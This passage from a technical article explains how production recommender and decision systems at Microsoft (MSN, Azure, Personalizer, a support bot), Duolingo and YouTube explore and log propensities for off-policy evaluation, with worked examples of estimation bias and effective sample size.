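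Increasing clicks can reduce readers' longer-term interest, but visits per reader and average visit length held steady or improved during the tests. After these results, MSN made the service the default for all logged-in readers.

The editors chose the articles the service could pick from, and they could lock a slot so that the service could not change it. They tended to lock the most important slots. Locking kept random articles out of a slot but also prevented the service from improving it. Each time the editors unlocked a more important slot, clicks and engagement rose significantly.

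### How a wrong propensity spoils the estimates

All estimates from the log depend on its recorded propensities. Suppose an editor replaces the service's choice with one particular story on 10% of displays, and the log records that story as if the service had chosen it. With 20 articles and ε = 0.33, the service gave the story a probability of 0.0165. The story actually appears on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0165, or about 11.5%, of displays. Inverse propensity scoring counts each of these records about 61 times, so the estimated click rate of a policy that always shows the story is about seven times too high.

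Agarwal and colleagues simulated this kind of error with a day of MSN records. They overrode 10% of the actions without correcting the propensities, trained a policy on the first 80% of the day and tested it on the rest. During training, the program predicts each record before learning from it, so its running estimate of the click rate is normally fair. With the altered records, the training estimate was 3.0 times the test result, compared with about 1.1 times with correct records.

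In a second simulation, the model received an extra feature that marked which article the service had drawn. An engineer can introduce this error by copying the wrong column from the log. A model with this feature can pick the logged article every time, so every record counts with its full weight. With 20 articles, those weights average 20, so the estimate can be up to 20 times too high. In the simulation, the estimate was 8.7 times the test result, because the feature is not available when the model makes a real choice.

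Errors like these also defeat the automatic check that relies on the estimates. If editors often force in the story at the top of their own ranking, their ranking will look several times better than it is, and the check will discard a good model. If the forced stories happen to be the ones the learned policy favours, the check will pass a bad model. Adding up the weights of the matching records can reveal the problem. For any policy, the total should be about the number of records in the log, but in the example above it is seven times that number.

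The Decision Service avoids these errors by recording the original choice and its propensity when it draws an article, even if an editor later replaces it. It attributes any click to the original choice, so the estimated value of that choice includes the chance that an editor would replace the article. The estimates stay unbiased as long as editors keep overriding choices in the same way. If editors start overriding more often or for different reasons, the old records become less reliable.

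In MSN's first experiment, the system performed poorly partly because it recorded a click as 0 and no click as −1, instead of 1 and 0. Both versions rank policies identically, but the −1 version has more variance because the large weights fall on the many displays without a click rather than the few with one. For an article with a click rate of 3% and a propensity of 0.0165, the variance formula from the first section gives about 32 times as much variance with the −1 version, so the page would need about 32 times as many records for the same accuracy.

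### Live comparison with a safe policy

The service can estimate the click rates of many policies while the page is running, including the editors' order and the model in use. Agarwal and colleagues checked these estimates for three simple policies that always show the editors' first, second or third article. On each of two days, they compared the day's estimates with the click rates of the same articles in a control group, and the estimates were never off by more than 2.5%. Estimates from shorter periods are less reliable. When the researchers trained a policy from scratch, the estimates for both the policy and the editors' order varied widely at first.

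The researchers write that a control loop could use the estimates to replace the live policy automatically, but they do not report running one at MSN. The service displayed the estimates on a dashboard, so replacing a bad policy presumably depended on someone noticing the problem there.

An automatic version would still need time to react. The joining service holds a new model's first decisions for ten minutes, and at 1,000 requests a second the model would make 600,000 decisions in that time. In the earlier example of a faulty model, fewer than 7,000 decisions were enough to detect the damage at ε = 0.33. On a site as busy as MSN, the wait for rewards would therefore delay a rollback much more than the need to collect enough data would.

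### Unresponsive machines in Azure

In some systems, the trusted default already produces the information that exploration is meant to supply. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs customers' virtual machines on physical machines that sometimes stop responding. The controller can either wait for a machine to recover or reboot it and set up its virtual machines again. Rebooting and setup may take more than ten minutes. According to Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, Azure's safe default was to always wait the maximum of ten minutes.

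This default shows the outcome of every shorter wait. If a machine recovers after four minutes, a five-minute wait would have been long enough, and a two-minute wait would have led to an unnecessary reboot. If it has not recovered after ten minutes, every shorter wait would also have ended in a reboot, but sooner. The engineers could therefore compare all the options without randomizing.

Because the data were complete, the researchers could also compare estimates from inverse propensity scoring with a learned policy's true performance. For each machine, they hid the outcomes of all but one randomly chosen wait, then estimated the policy's performance from what remained. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8%, and 95% of the estimates were within 20% of the true value. The Azure team put learned policies into production because of these results. The method worked much less well for spreading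 requests across servers and for deciding what to keep in a cache, because one choice changes the conditions for later ones and the contextual bandit setting assumes that this doesn't happen.

Once a learned policy starts choosing shorter waits, the log no longer shows what longer waits would have achieved for every machine. Suppose the policy waits ten minutes for a random 35% of machines and three minutes for the rest, and 60% of all machines recover within three minutes. The log always shows when those 60% recovered. For the other 40%, it shows what a five-minute wait would have achieved only if the machine was among the random 35%. An engineer who pools the complete records would conclude that 81% of machines recover within three minutes.

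In *SAYER*, Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias with Azure's production data. They took two months of complete records, from when the controller always waited ten minutes, and built a second dataset with only the information that a later, more optimised policy would have revealed. Estimates from the incomplete data overstated a candidate policy's cost by 9%, and adding more data did not help. To correct the bias, they calculate the probability that the log will reveal each outcome, including outcomes of waits the controller did not choose, and use it to weight the records.

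They also report that Azure still waited the full ten minutes on 35% of decisions. This is about the same share as MSN's, but Azure explores by using its old safe default. Waiting the full ten minutes reveals the outcome of all ten possible waits. If the controller instead drew a wait at random on 35% of decisions and learned only about that wait, it would draw each one on only 3.5% of decisions.

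The loss in reward is also limited. By the formula from the first section, following the old rule of waiting ten minutes on 35% of decisions gives up 35% of the learned policy's advantage over that rule. The average result can be worse than the old rule's only if the learned policy is itself worse. MSN had no equivalent option, because showing the editors' first choice gives no information about how the other articles would have done.

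### From the Decision Service to Azure Personalizer

Microsoft turned the research system into a commercial product. According to Microsoft Research's *Multiworld Testing*, the company first released the system internally in June 2015 and announced it publicly in July 2016. A hosted version, the Custom Decision Service, entered public preview in May 2017. That preview became Azure Personalizer, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning*. Microsoft teams also used the technology in a support assistant and a query optimizer.

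An application using Personalizer sent a Rank call containing the context and a list of actions, then showed the action the service returned. Later it sent a Reward call with a score from 0 to 1. Microsoft described the exploration method as epsilon-greedy and let customers set the percentage of Rank calls used for exploration. The service decided whether to explore on each call separately, so the same user could get a random action on one visit and the model's choice on the next.

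Microsoft called the exploration percentage a business decision. It warned that at 0% the model would stagnate and drift, and that at 100% nothing the service learned would affect what users saw. Its documentation gave no recommended rate between those extremes. Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning program behind both services, defaults to 5%.

Customers also set how long the service waited for a reward and how often it trained a new model. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* suggests training every 15 minutes for live news and every hour for most other uses. Changing the exploration percentage reset the model and retrained it on the last two days of data. That would matter little on a news page, where a two-day-old policy is less than half as good as a new one. A shop whose customers' tastes change slowly could lose months of useful evidence by adjusting ε, which makes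 it hard to reduce exploration gradually.

### What apprentice mode could learn

A new Personalizer model started untrained, so Microsoft offered apprentice mode, which trained the model before it affected users. In this mode, the application put its own choice first in the list, and the Rank call always returned that choice. Users therefore saw what they would have seen without Personalizer, while the model learned to imitate the application's existing rule, which Microsoft called the baseline.

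This protected users completely, but without exploration the model could observe only the default action's rewards, which Microsoft gave as the reason for its slow learning. Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* contradicts part of that explanation, stating that Reward calls did not affect training in this mode. On either account, the model had no evidence for preferring a different action, and Microsoft said that it could approach the baseline's performance but never exceed it.

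Apprentice mode could still show whether the application was sending usable data. If the model could not predict the baseline's choices, the features probably lacked information that the existing rule used. Microsoft estimated that a customer might need about 50,000 past events before the model matched 60–80% of the baseline's choices. It also warned that the mode could struggle if editors chose the baseline content, because their reasons might not appear in the features. Editors chose the baseline content on MSN's home page, where the earlier service had its best-known success.

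Once the model matched the baseline often enough, the customer could switch the service to online mode, where the model made the choices and exploration began. The concept page listed 60–80% agreement as sufficient, and the configuration guide listed 75–85%. These figures don't show how well the model would perform after the switch, because until then the application showed the baseline's action whenever the two disagreed, and the reward for the model's choice remained unknown.

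Because rewards could not be negative, a worst case can still be calculated. Suppose the model agrees with the baseline on the calls that bring in 80% of the baseline's reward, the application has ten actions, and ε is 0.2. Under the standard formula, online mode takes the baseline's action with probability 0.82 when the two agree and 0.02 when they disagree. It keeps at least 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 66%, of the baseline's reward. With agreement on 60% of the reward, the minimum is 50%. Other actions usually earn something, so the actual loss should be much smaller, but a high match alone does not guarantee this.

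### Does 20% exploration limit matching to 80%?

Perry (2022) posted the question *Difference between Matched Rewards and Observed Rewards in Azure Personalizer?* on Microsoft's support forum. A Microsoft employee replied that matched rewards are the percentage of the time that Personalizer's best action is the same as the baseline's, and that with exploration set to 20%, this percentage would never exceed 80% on average.

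The 80% limit is right if exploration always chooses an action other than the best one, as Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* defines it. But Taymanov's *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer* describes Personalizer as powered by Vowpal Wabbit. In Vowpal Wabbit's epsilon-greedy code, *cb_explore_adf_greedy.cc*, the random draw can also select the best action, as in the first section's formula, so the limit is 1 − ε + ε/K.

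| Number of actions | Highest average match at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 80.4% |

So 80% is a good approximation for long lists and clearly too low for short ones. The employee's definition doesn't fit the limit either, because exploration doesn't change which action the model rates best, and a perfect imitator would match the baseline 100% of the time at any ε. A limit makes sense only if the service compares the baseline with the action it would have drawn, including random draws. This fits Microsoft's advice to shorten the list when progress in apprentice mode is slow, so that each action has a better chance of being explored.

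A customer should read the reported match differently depending on whether the service compares best actions or drawn actions. With ten actions and ε = 0.2, a match of 80% means that the model agrees with the baseline on 80% of calls if the service compares best actions, and on 97.5% if it compares drawn actions. In the second case, the reported match cannot rise much higher, so the customer would gain nothing by waiting for it to.

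Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. It recommended that customers move to learning-loop, an open-source project it publishes.

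## Microsoft's support assistant: why it gave up epsilon-greedy

Microsoft also built parts of the Decision Service into its Virtual Agent, a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about Windows, Office, Xbox and other products. Its engineers first used epsilon-greedy but later dropped it because the logs held too little evidence about the new policies they wanted to test. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) explain the change in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*.

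### The assistant's two tasks

In one task, the assistant must decide whether a customer's typed question is clear enough to answer. Retrieval programs supply a short list of possible answers. The policy can open one of them directly, ask a yes-or-no question to check what the customer means, offer two to four topics along with "None of the above", or reply that it did not understand. The context is the question plus facts such as the customer's operating system. After giving an answer, the assistant asks whether it helped, and the customer's yes or no is the main reward. The team also tracked how often customers asked for a human agent, since these requests add to call-centre costs, but did not train the policy to reduce them.

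The other task is to recommend solutions before the customer types anything. A Windows 10 user who clicks "Get help" on a settings page sees six suggestions. The context includes the page the user came from, the network type and the battery state. A model cuts about 3,000 solutions down to at most 18, and the system explores among those. If the model's confidence is low, the assistant falls back on six options that editors chose.

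This fallback gives users the same list they would have seen without the model. It also provides some information about other solutions, because users who find nothing useful in the list can type a question, and the team trained the model on the content that matched those questions. However, the fallback depends on the model's confidence, so it will not trigger when the model is confident but wrong.

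### How 100,000 records can be worth 1,000

The team judged its logs by their effective sample size. To evaluate a new policy, each record gets a weight w, which is the probability the new policy gives to the logged action divided by that action's propensity. The effective sample size of the log is then

n_e = (Σw)² / Σw²

n_e equals the number of records if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. According to *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020), an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights is about as good as one from n_e decisions made by the new policy itself.

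Karampatziakis and colleagues give an example with 20 actions and ε = 0.1. The default's action has a propensity of 0.905, and each of the others has 0.005. The new policy picks one action in each context, agreeing with the default in half of the contexts and picking another action arbitrarily in the rest. On average, 100,000 records divide as follows:

| Records | Number | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
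|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy agrees with the default, and the log has that action | 45,250 | 1.105 | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| New policy departs from the default, and the log has its choice | 250 | 200 | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| The log has a different action | 54,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effective sample size is 100,000² divided by 10,055,000, or about 995. The mean squared weight is 0.5/0.905 + 0.5/0.005, which is about 100, so n records give an effective sample size of about 0.01n. Half of the total weight comes from 250 records.

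The figure of 0.01n holds only if the new policy always chooses the same action in a given context. If it chose at random among the other 19 actions whenever it departed from the default, no weight would exceed about 10.5 and the figure would be 0.17n.

Raising ε increases the log's value only slowly. At MSN's rate of 0.33, the log would be worth about 0.03n, and even entirely random choices would make it worth only 0.05n.

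A small log can also make the effective sample size misleadingly high. With 100 records in the same example, there is a 78% chance that none of them contains an action that the new policy would choose instead of the default. In that case, the log has about 45 matches, all with the same weight, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 45. Yet the log contains no evidence about half of the new policy's choices. Adding up the weights would reveal the gap, since they come to about 50 instead of 100. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula partly because it uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being estimated.

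Effective sample size is still a useful check. In simulations for *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020), significance tests alone passed too many policies that differed a lot from the logging policy but were not better. Also requiring a minimum effective sample size helped filter them out.

### Exploring by rank

Epsilon-greedy suited the assistant's original policy, a mixture of rules and machine-learning models that returned a single best action. Softmax needs a comparable score for every candidate. The retrieval programs produced scores, but each used its own scale, and none corresponded reliably to a chance of success. Suppose one program gives its best answer a score of 0.9 and another gives its best answer 12. With λ = 1, softmax would choose the second answer more than 60,000 times as often as the first, even if the two were equally good.

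The team therefore used the order of the candidates instead of their raw scores.

1. The system adjusts the scores by a rule of thumb and ranks the candidates, always putting the old policy's choice first.
2. Each rank has a fixed weight that the engineers set by hand. The weights never increase down the list, and from some rank onwards they are all equal.
3. The system divides each weight by the total for the candidates available in this context, which gives their probabilities.
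4. It draws one candidate and logs its probability as the propensity.

For example, the weights might be 362, 12, 6 and 4 for the first four ranks and 1 for each of the other 16. With all 20 candidates available, the first four have probabilities of 0.905, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.01, and each of the rest has 0.0025. With only three, the probabilities are 0.953, 0.032 and 0.016.

These weights choose the default exactly as often as epsilon-greedy does at ε = 0.1, so any difference in effective sample size comes from how each method divides the remaining 9.5% of the probability. The table again assumes a new policy that agrees with the default in half of the contexts.

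| New policy's choice in the other half of contexts | Epsilon-greedy | Rank weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always the second-ranked candidate | 0.010n | 0.058n |
| Second-ranked in 30% of all contexts, third in 10%, fourth in 5%, lower in 5% | 0.010n | 0.024n |
| Always a candidate ranked fifth or lower | 0.010n | 0.005n |

Weighting candidates by rank assumes that the next policy will mostly choose candidates that already rank high. If the ranking is poor, the log is less useful than one from epsilon-greedy. A bad conversion between the programs' scales can still misrank a candidate, but it can't give that candidate nearly all the probability, as it could under softmax.

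Fixed weights also give the second-ranked candidate the same probability whether it is almost as good as the first or far worse. Karampatziakis and colleagues therefore treat ranking as a temporary method. Once a learned model becomes the default, they recommend using its scores to explore, for example with softmax.

### Systems A and B

The evidence from production is a single chart comparing two systems. System A used epsilon-greedy, and system B, a redesign, used the rank weights. For each system, the chart shows an offline estimate of how much a new policy's reward would differ from the production policy's, with a 90% confidence interval. Karampatziakis and colleagues describe B's estimates as much more robust.

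The paper does not give the value of ε, the number of records or the limits of the intervals. B differed from A in ways besides its exploration method, so the chart can't show how much of the improvement came from the rank weights. The effective sample size calculation is stronger evidence, if the candidates' order is reasonably good.

### When uniform exploration makes sense

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the constant propensities of uniform exploration simplify both the modelling and the engineering. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove that uniform exploration also minimises the worst-case error when an operator knows nothing about the rewards or about the policies that will need testing.

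Operators usually know more than that. In one simulation with 10,000 actions, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a policy that chose among the ten best. Their estimates were as accurate with 1,000 records from a policy that chose among the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards as with 100,000 records from uniform choice. This example favors targeted logging because the policy being evaluated made choices so similar to those in the targeted log.

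In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) objected to uniform exploration because it puts users at risk and because an improved policy often resembles the current one. They were working at Microsoft on a search engine's spelling corrector, which could try several corrections of a query at once. To collect data, they always included the correction with the highest score and added each of the others with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how close its score was to the highest. Estimates from a week of this data, about 15 million searches, closely matched the live results of another policy. Always including the top-scoring correction protected users from losing it, but the data can't be used to evaluate a policy that leaves it out.

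Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, show that mixing in uniform choice can be wasteful even when the operator knows nothing about rewards. In their example, a production policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the logging policy must keep at least 80% of its reward whatever the actions are worth. Mixing in as much uniform choice as this condition allows gives probabilities of 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Giving the spare probability to the rarest actions first also meets the condition and gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, so the smallest probability is 27% higher.

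However, the uniform mix is optimal by their measure when the production policy always picks a single action, as the support assistant's old policy did. So the case against epsilon-greedy there depends on the team having some idea of which alternatives were plausible, because otherwise it had no reason to prefer one over another.

The advice to move to softmax also has limits. In simulations with 100,000 actions, Douglas and colleagues found that even the best softmax setting had nearly 50 times the mean squared error of a policy that picked uniformly from a well-chosen number of top actions. With so many actions, the small probabilities that softmax gives to poor ones add up. This is much less of a problem for the assistant, which has short lists of candidates.

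### Rules that exploration cannot break

In the assistant's original design, hand-written rules surrounded the component that the team wanted to improve. The rules could withhold some candidates from the component, skip it or replace its decision. When they skipped it, the log had no record. When they replaced its decision, the engineers could hardly work out the probability of the action the customer saw. MSN had the same problem with its editors.

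The redesigned system applies the rules before the random draw. It collects the possible actions, removes those the rules forbid in the current context, and gets the probabilities of the rest from the policy. Then it draws an action, logs it with its propensity, and responds. If a customer asks for a human agent, the rules forbid everything except providing one, so exploration can't produce any other response. The rules hold for every decision, not just on average, but the system can still choose a permitted answer that is useless to the customer.

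Only some of the old rules became permanent limits of this kind. Most of the others were guesses developers had made before they had data. One such rule favoured step-by-step dialogues over support articles, although an article may be the only help available for an uncommon problem. In the new design, these guesses can be part of the starting policy, and exploration can test them. The log also includes the actions the rules removed, so analysts can study the effect of changing a rule.

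When the team relaxes a rule, the old log has no evidence about the newly allowed actions. Karampatziakis and colleagues recommend putting a low cap on the probability of choosing them. With a cap of 1%, for instance, a bad new action would affect at most 1,000 of every 100,000 decisions. The engineers could raise the cap as they collected evidence.

Exploration can also confuse customers. If a customer repeats a question to try another of the suggested options, the list may have changed. To make the responses more predictable, the team seeds the random draw with a value unique to the user.

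### Training the new policy to stay close

The team also increased the effective sample size after collecting the data, by adding a training penalty for policies that differed from the logging policy. This raised the effective sample size up to fivefold with little effect on the average reward. A fivefold rise makes confidence intervals about 2.2 times narrower. Several ways of measuring the difference between policies worked equally well.

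The earlier example shows how a gain of that size can arise. If the new policy agrees with the default in 90% of contexts instead of 50%, the mean squared weight falls from about 100 to 21, so n records are worth 0.048n instead of 0.01n.

The penalty also reduces overfitting. Under epsilon-greedy, one satisfied customer whose record has a weight of 200 counts as much as 181 satisfied customers who saw the default's action. A training program that is free to choose any policy can get a high estimate by matching a few such lucky records. Capping the weights would also limit this, but Karampatziakis and colleagues regard that as a temporary fix.

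A policy that stays close to the old one can't improve much in a single step. The assistant's logging policy changed regularly, such as once a day, so improvements could accumulate as each new policy collected data around its own choices. If the logging policy is bad, the penalty is less helpful because it pulls the new policy towards the same mistakes.

### What exploration cost

Karampatziakis and colleagues found the effect of controlled exploration on business metrics "indistinguishable from statistical fluctuations". They give no figures for this, so a reader can't tell how large a loss the fluctuations might have hidden.

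A later test on the same assistant gives a rough idea of how large a loss could go unnoticed. In *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot*, Sajeev, Huang and colleagues (2021) measured the problem resolution rate, the share of sessions with a survey answer in which the customer said the problem was solved. In one A/B test with about 36,000 such sessions, the rate rose by 1.13% (p = 0.24). This implies that a change would have to reach about 1.9% to be statistically significant in a test of that size. Exploration would cause a loss that large if it replaced the default on 9.5% of decisions with answers that solved 80% as many problems. Such a loss could matter to a service with millions of users and still look like noise. Comparing a large group of users who get exploration with one that doesn't would measure the loss directly.

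### A later version and its fallback

By 2021, the team had moved to exploration methods that account for the amount of evidence for each action. It used a rule called EwS to choose responses to typed questions. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(−2·b·g²), where g is the gap between its predicted reward and the best one, and b measures how much relevant data the model has. With a gap of 0.1, an action gets 37% of the best action's probability when b is 50, but less than 0.01% when b is 500. EwS also gives an explicit propensity for the log, which Thompson sampling does not.

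For recommendations in Windows settings, the team used Thompson sampling and changed the fallback. The system added up the sampled scores of the solutions in each list, its own and the editors', and showed the list with the higher total. This probably protected users less than it seems to, because if both totals use the same sampled scores, the system's list already contains the highest ones. The editors' list can then have the higher total only if it is longer or includes solutions that an earlier filter removed.

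In an A/B test, more users engaged with the assistant under the first version of this policy than under the editors' lists, and more sessions appeared to end successfully, so the team gave it to all users. The team then restored the editors' lists for a small share of traffic as a check. Over time, the learned policy's problem resolution rate fell below that of the editors' lists, although it still did better on the other two measures. The automatic fallback had not prevented this decline, so the editors' lists were useful mainly as a live comparison.

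The team responded by giving survey answers more weight in the scores when there were enough answers. Over several weeks of monitoring, the revised policy raised the problem resolution rate by 2.36% and reduced requests for human agents by 4.09%.

For typed questions, a new learned policy solved more problems than the old rules, but the rules led to fewer requests for a human agent. Sajeev and colleagues think this is because the learned policy more often decides that no answer fits and shows none. Returning to the rules would therefore reduce the load on the call centre but solve fewer problems.

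## Duolingo and YouTube: softmax choice in consumer products

Softmax needs scores that are comparable across options, which Microsoft's support assistant lacked at first. Duolingo, a language-learning app, found a way to calculate such scores for its daily practice reminders. Yancey and Settles (2020) describe the method, the Recovering Difference Softmax algorithm, in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*.

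Staff write the reminders in advance, and the app picks one for each learner each day. The reward is 1 if the learner then completes a lesson and 0 if not. According to Duolingo's blog, the app used to pick messages at random. This did not favour the better messages, but the app kept trying all of them, so its log was a good starting point for learning. The team analysed about 200 million reminders from a 34-day period. The data Duolingo later released to other researchers record whether each learner responded within two hours.

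### Scoring messages for different audiences

A message's average reward is a poor measure of how well it works because different messages go to different people. Some make sense only for learners who have placed a bet on their streak, the number of days in a row they have practised. Others go out only on Mondays. Learners with long streaks tend to practise regardless of which reminder they get, so a message for this group looks effective even if its wording makes no difference.

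Yancey and Settles therefore compare each message with the others that the same learners could have received. For message a, they use only the occasions when a was eligible:

score(a) = (r_sent − r_other) / r_other

Here r_sent is the average reward when the app sent a, and r_other is the average when it sent something else. Suppose learners with a streak bet complete a lesson after 29.4% of reminders with message A and after 30% of reminders with other messages they could have received. A's score is −0.02. Message B can go to anyone, and its two rates are 12.24% and 12%, so its score is 0.02. B scores higher because it does better than its alternatives, even though A's raw rate is more than twice B's.

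Dividing by r_other also makes the scores comparable across audiences. A message that raises the rate from 30% to 30.6% scores 0.02 as well, so the same temperature can work for both groups.

The comparison needs an adjustment if learners differ in how many messages they can receive. Under random choice, a learner with two eligible messages gets each of them half the time, while a learner with ten gets each a tenth of the time. Learners with few eligible messages therefore make up a larger share of the records in which the app sent a than of the records in r_other. An analyst can give both averages the same mix of learners by weighting each record in r_other by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the app would have sent a. The weight is 1 for the learner with two messages and 1/9 for the learner with ten.

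### How a recently used message recovers

Duolingo also found that a message works especially well when it is new to the learner and that this effect wears off. An ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best message and send it every day until nobody noticed it. The Recovering Difference Softmax algorithm subtracts a penalty that shrinks with time:

adjusted score(a) = score(a) − γ·2^(−d/h)

Here, d is the number of days since the learner last received the message, γ is the penalty immediately after sending, and h is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. Duolingo based this decay on the forgetting curve it uses to model how people remember words. Messages the learner has never seen have no penalty. Softmax with temperature τ then turns the adjusted scores of the eligible messages into probabilities.

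In a hypothetical example, three messages have scores of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, with τ = 0.01, γ = 0.04 and h = 10 days. The table shows how the probability of choosing each message depends on when the learner last saw the first one, assuming the other two have no penalty.

| First message last seen | Its adjusted score | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.020 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
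| 1 day ago | −0.017 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 10 days ago | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 30 days ago | 0.015 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

With scores this small, a temperature of 1 would give each message about a one-in-three chance on any day.

Variety is valuable here even if the system has exact scores for every message. The day after the learner sees the first message, its adjusted score is lower than the third message's, so sending a different message is the better choice. Doing so also provides data and gives the first message's score time to recover. The earlier formula for the reward that epsilon-greedy loses by exploring assumes that an action's average reward does not depend on how often the system takes it. Applying that formula to reminders, with the best message's rate when fresh as the default's reward, would overstate the loss.

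The penalty would cause some rotation even in a greedy system, which would move on to the next message after each reminder. Softmax also occasionally tests messages with lower scores, and it keeps learners with the same history from all getting the same sequence.

### Duolingo's results and its screening of new messages

In live use, the algorithm increased daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a baseline that Yancey and Settles describe as strong. Duolingo reports that the improvement was visible within weeks and brought tens of thousands of new learners back to their lessons. These figures are for the whole algorithm, so they do not separate the effect of softmax from the effects of better scores and of spacing out the messages. Measuring active users was a useful check on the reward, because a learner who switches off annoying reminders counts as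 a single 0 in the training data but may also stop using the app.

Duolingo tests new messages on a small number of learners and adds only the best to the permanent pool. If 1% of learners take part in a test and the new message lowers their lesson completion by 10%, the app loses only 0.1% of completed lessons while the test runs. Screening also limits the damage if the scores later fail, because the app would still send a message that had passed a test. Choosing at random from the pool would be a natural fallback and would keep producing data on every message.

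The tests may make new messages look better than they are, because everyone in the test is seeing the message for the first time, when it is most persuasive. A fairer test would continue until the novelty had worn off, or compare the message with another equally new one.

It is not publicly known whether Duolingo still uses this algorithm. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn* (about early 2023), three people who had worked on the company's AI wrote that the app chose the wording of its notifications based on what had worked for the learner before, plus some novelty. That fits the algorithm, but they did not name it.

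### YouTube's partly fixed list

YouTube has millions of videos, too many to screen individually as Duolingo screens its messages. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, rejected epsilon-greedy because it would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations and a bad user experience. It would also have provided little data on any one video. With ten million videos and ε = 0.01, a billion recommendations would include, on average, only one random display of each video.

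YouTube's system is a candidate generator, one of many programs that select videos for the home page or the panel beside the video a user is watching. A separate ranking model scores the candidates before the user sees them. The generator summarises the user's past activity as a list of numbers and uses softmax to give every video a probability, normally at a temperature of 1. It then selects K videos.

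1. A fast approximate search finds the M most probable videos, where M is much larger than K.
2. The system discards all other videos and rescales the M probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It puts the K′ most probable videos on the list.
4. It fills the remaining K − K′ places by sampling from the other M − K′ videos.

Suppose M is 6, K is 3 and K′ is 2, and the six probabilities are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. The first two videos are always on the list. One of the other four fills the last place, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.11.

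Every list keeps some of the default policy's choices in its fixed places, whereas epsilon-greedy replaces the default's choice entirely on some decisions. Limiting softmax to the top M videos also keeps the small probabilities of poor videos from adding up across a large catalogue. An unsuitable video can appear only if the model mistakenly ranks it among the top M. Overman and Bayati's result for very many actions is another reason to expect little loss of reward.

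These protections also limit what the system can learn. It gets no feedback on videos outside the top M, and the ranking model may remove a sampled video before the user sees it. The top K′ videos are always on the list, so the system can't learn how the list would perform without them.

### Learning from mixed logs

Microsoft's Decision Service recorded a propensity for each choice. Chen and colleagues could not do this, because their training data came from several recommenders, some of which they did not control and some of which made no random choices. Instead, they trained a second softmax to estimate β, the probability that this mix of recommenders would show a given video to a given user. When training the new policy, they gave each record the usual weight, π/β, where π is the new policy's probability of showing the video and β replaces the recorded propensity.

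A small simulation shows why the weights are needed. Ten items have rewards of 1 to 10, and the log contains the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without weights, the learned policy gives the two middle items the highest probability, 13.6% each, and the best item only 4.5%. With weights, it learns to choose the best item. On YouTube, adding the weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's most frequent picks. Viewing time did not change significantly, but users watched 0.53% more videos.

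Because an error in β can make a weight far too large, Chen and colleagues capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

Weighting also created a problem for a system that recommends several videos at once. Training on the weighted records pushes nearly all of the probability onto the single best video, so the policy barely distinguishes good videos from poor ones when it samples the rest of the list. Chen and colleagues corrected this for a list of K videos by multiplying each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's probability. With K at 16, the factor is about 14 for a video whose probability is 1%, and less than 0.1 for one at 30%. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is likely to make the list, then lets other videos gain probability. This change increased viewing time by 0.85%.

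*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the effects of these changes cannot be added together to get a total, because each improved system became the control for the next test.

### What exploration was worth to YouTube

Chen and colleagues ran two tests of exploration before they made these changes to training. In the first, a small share of users got lists sampled at a temperature of 1, while the others got the K most probable videos from the same model. Viewing time did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that sampling did little direct harm. But the test could not show any benefit from the new data, because training stayed the same for everyone.

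The second test divided users into three groups.

| Share of users | Lists | Model trained on data from |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Most probable videos | The 90% group and the first 5% group |
| First 5% | Most probable videos | The 90% group and the first 5% group |
| Second 5% | Partly sampled | The 90% group and the second 5% group |

Both models therefore learned from 95% of users, but only one learned from sampled lists. Viewing time was 0.07% higher in the group with sampling, a small but statistically significant gain. This gain is net of any viewing time lost to sampling, because the same group also used the model that learned from the sampled lists.

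Only about one in nineteen users in that model's data had seen sampled lists. Chen and colleagues wrote that YouTube had since fully launched the policy and that they expected a larger gain, but they did not report one. Because exploration has diminishing returns, the gain probably would not grow in proportion to the data.

No public source confirms that YouTube still makes lists this way, but *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the training method for a system that also learns only from logs and estimates the old policy's probabilities.

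### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

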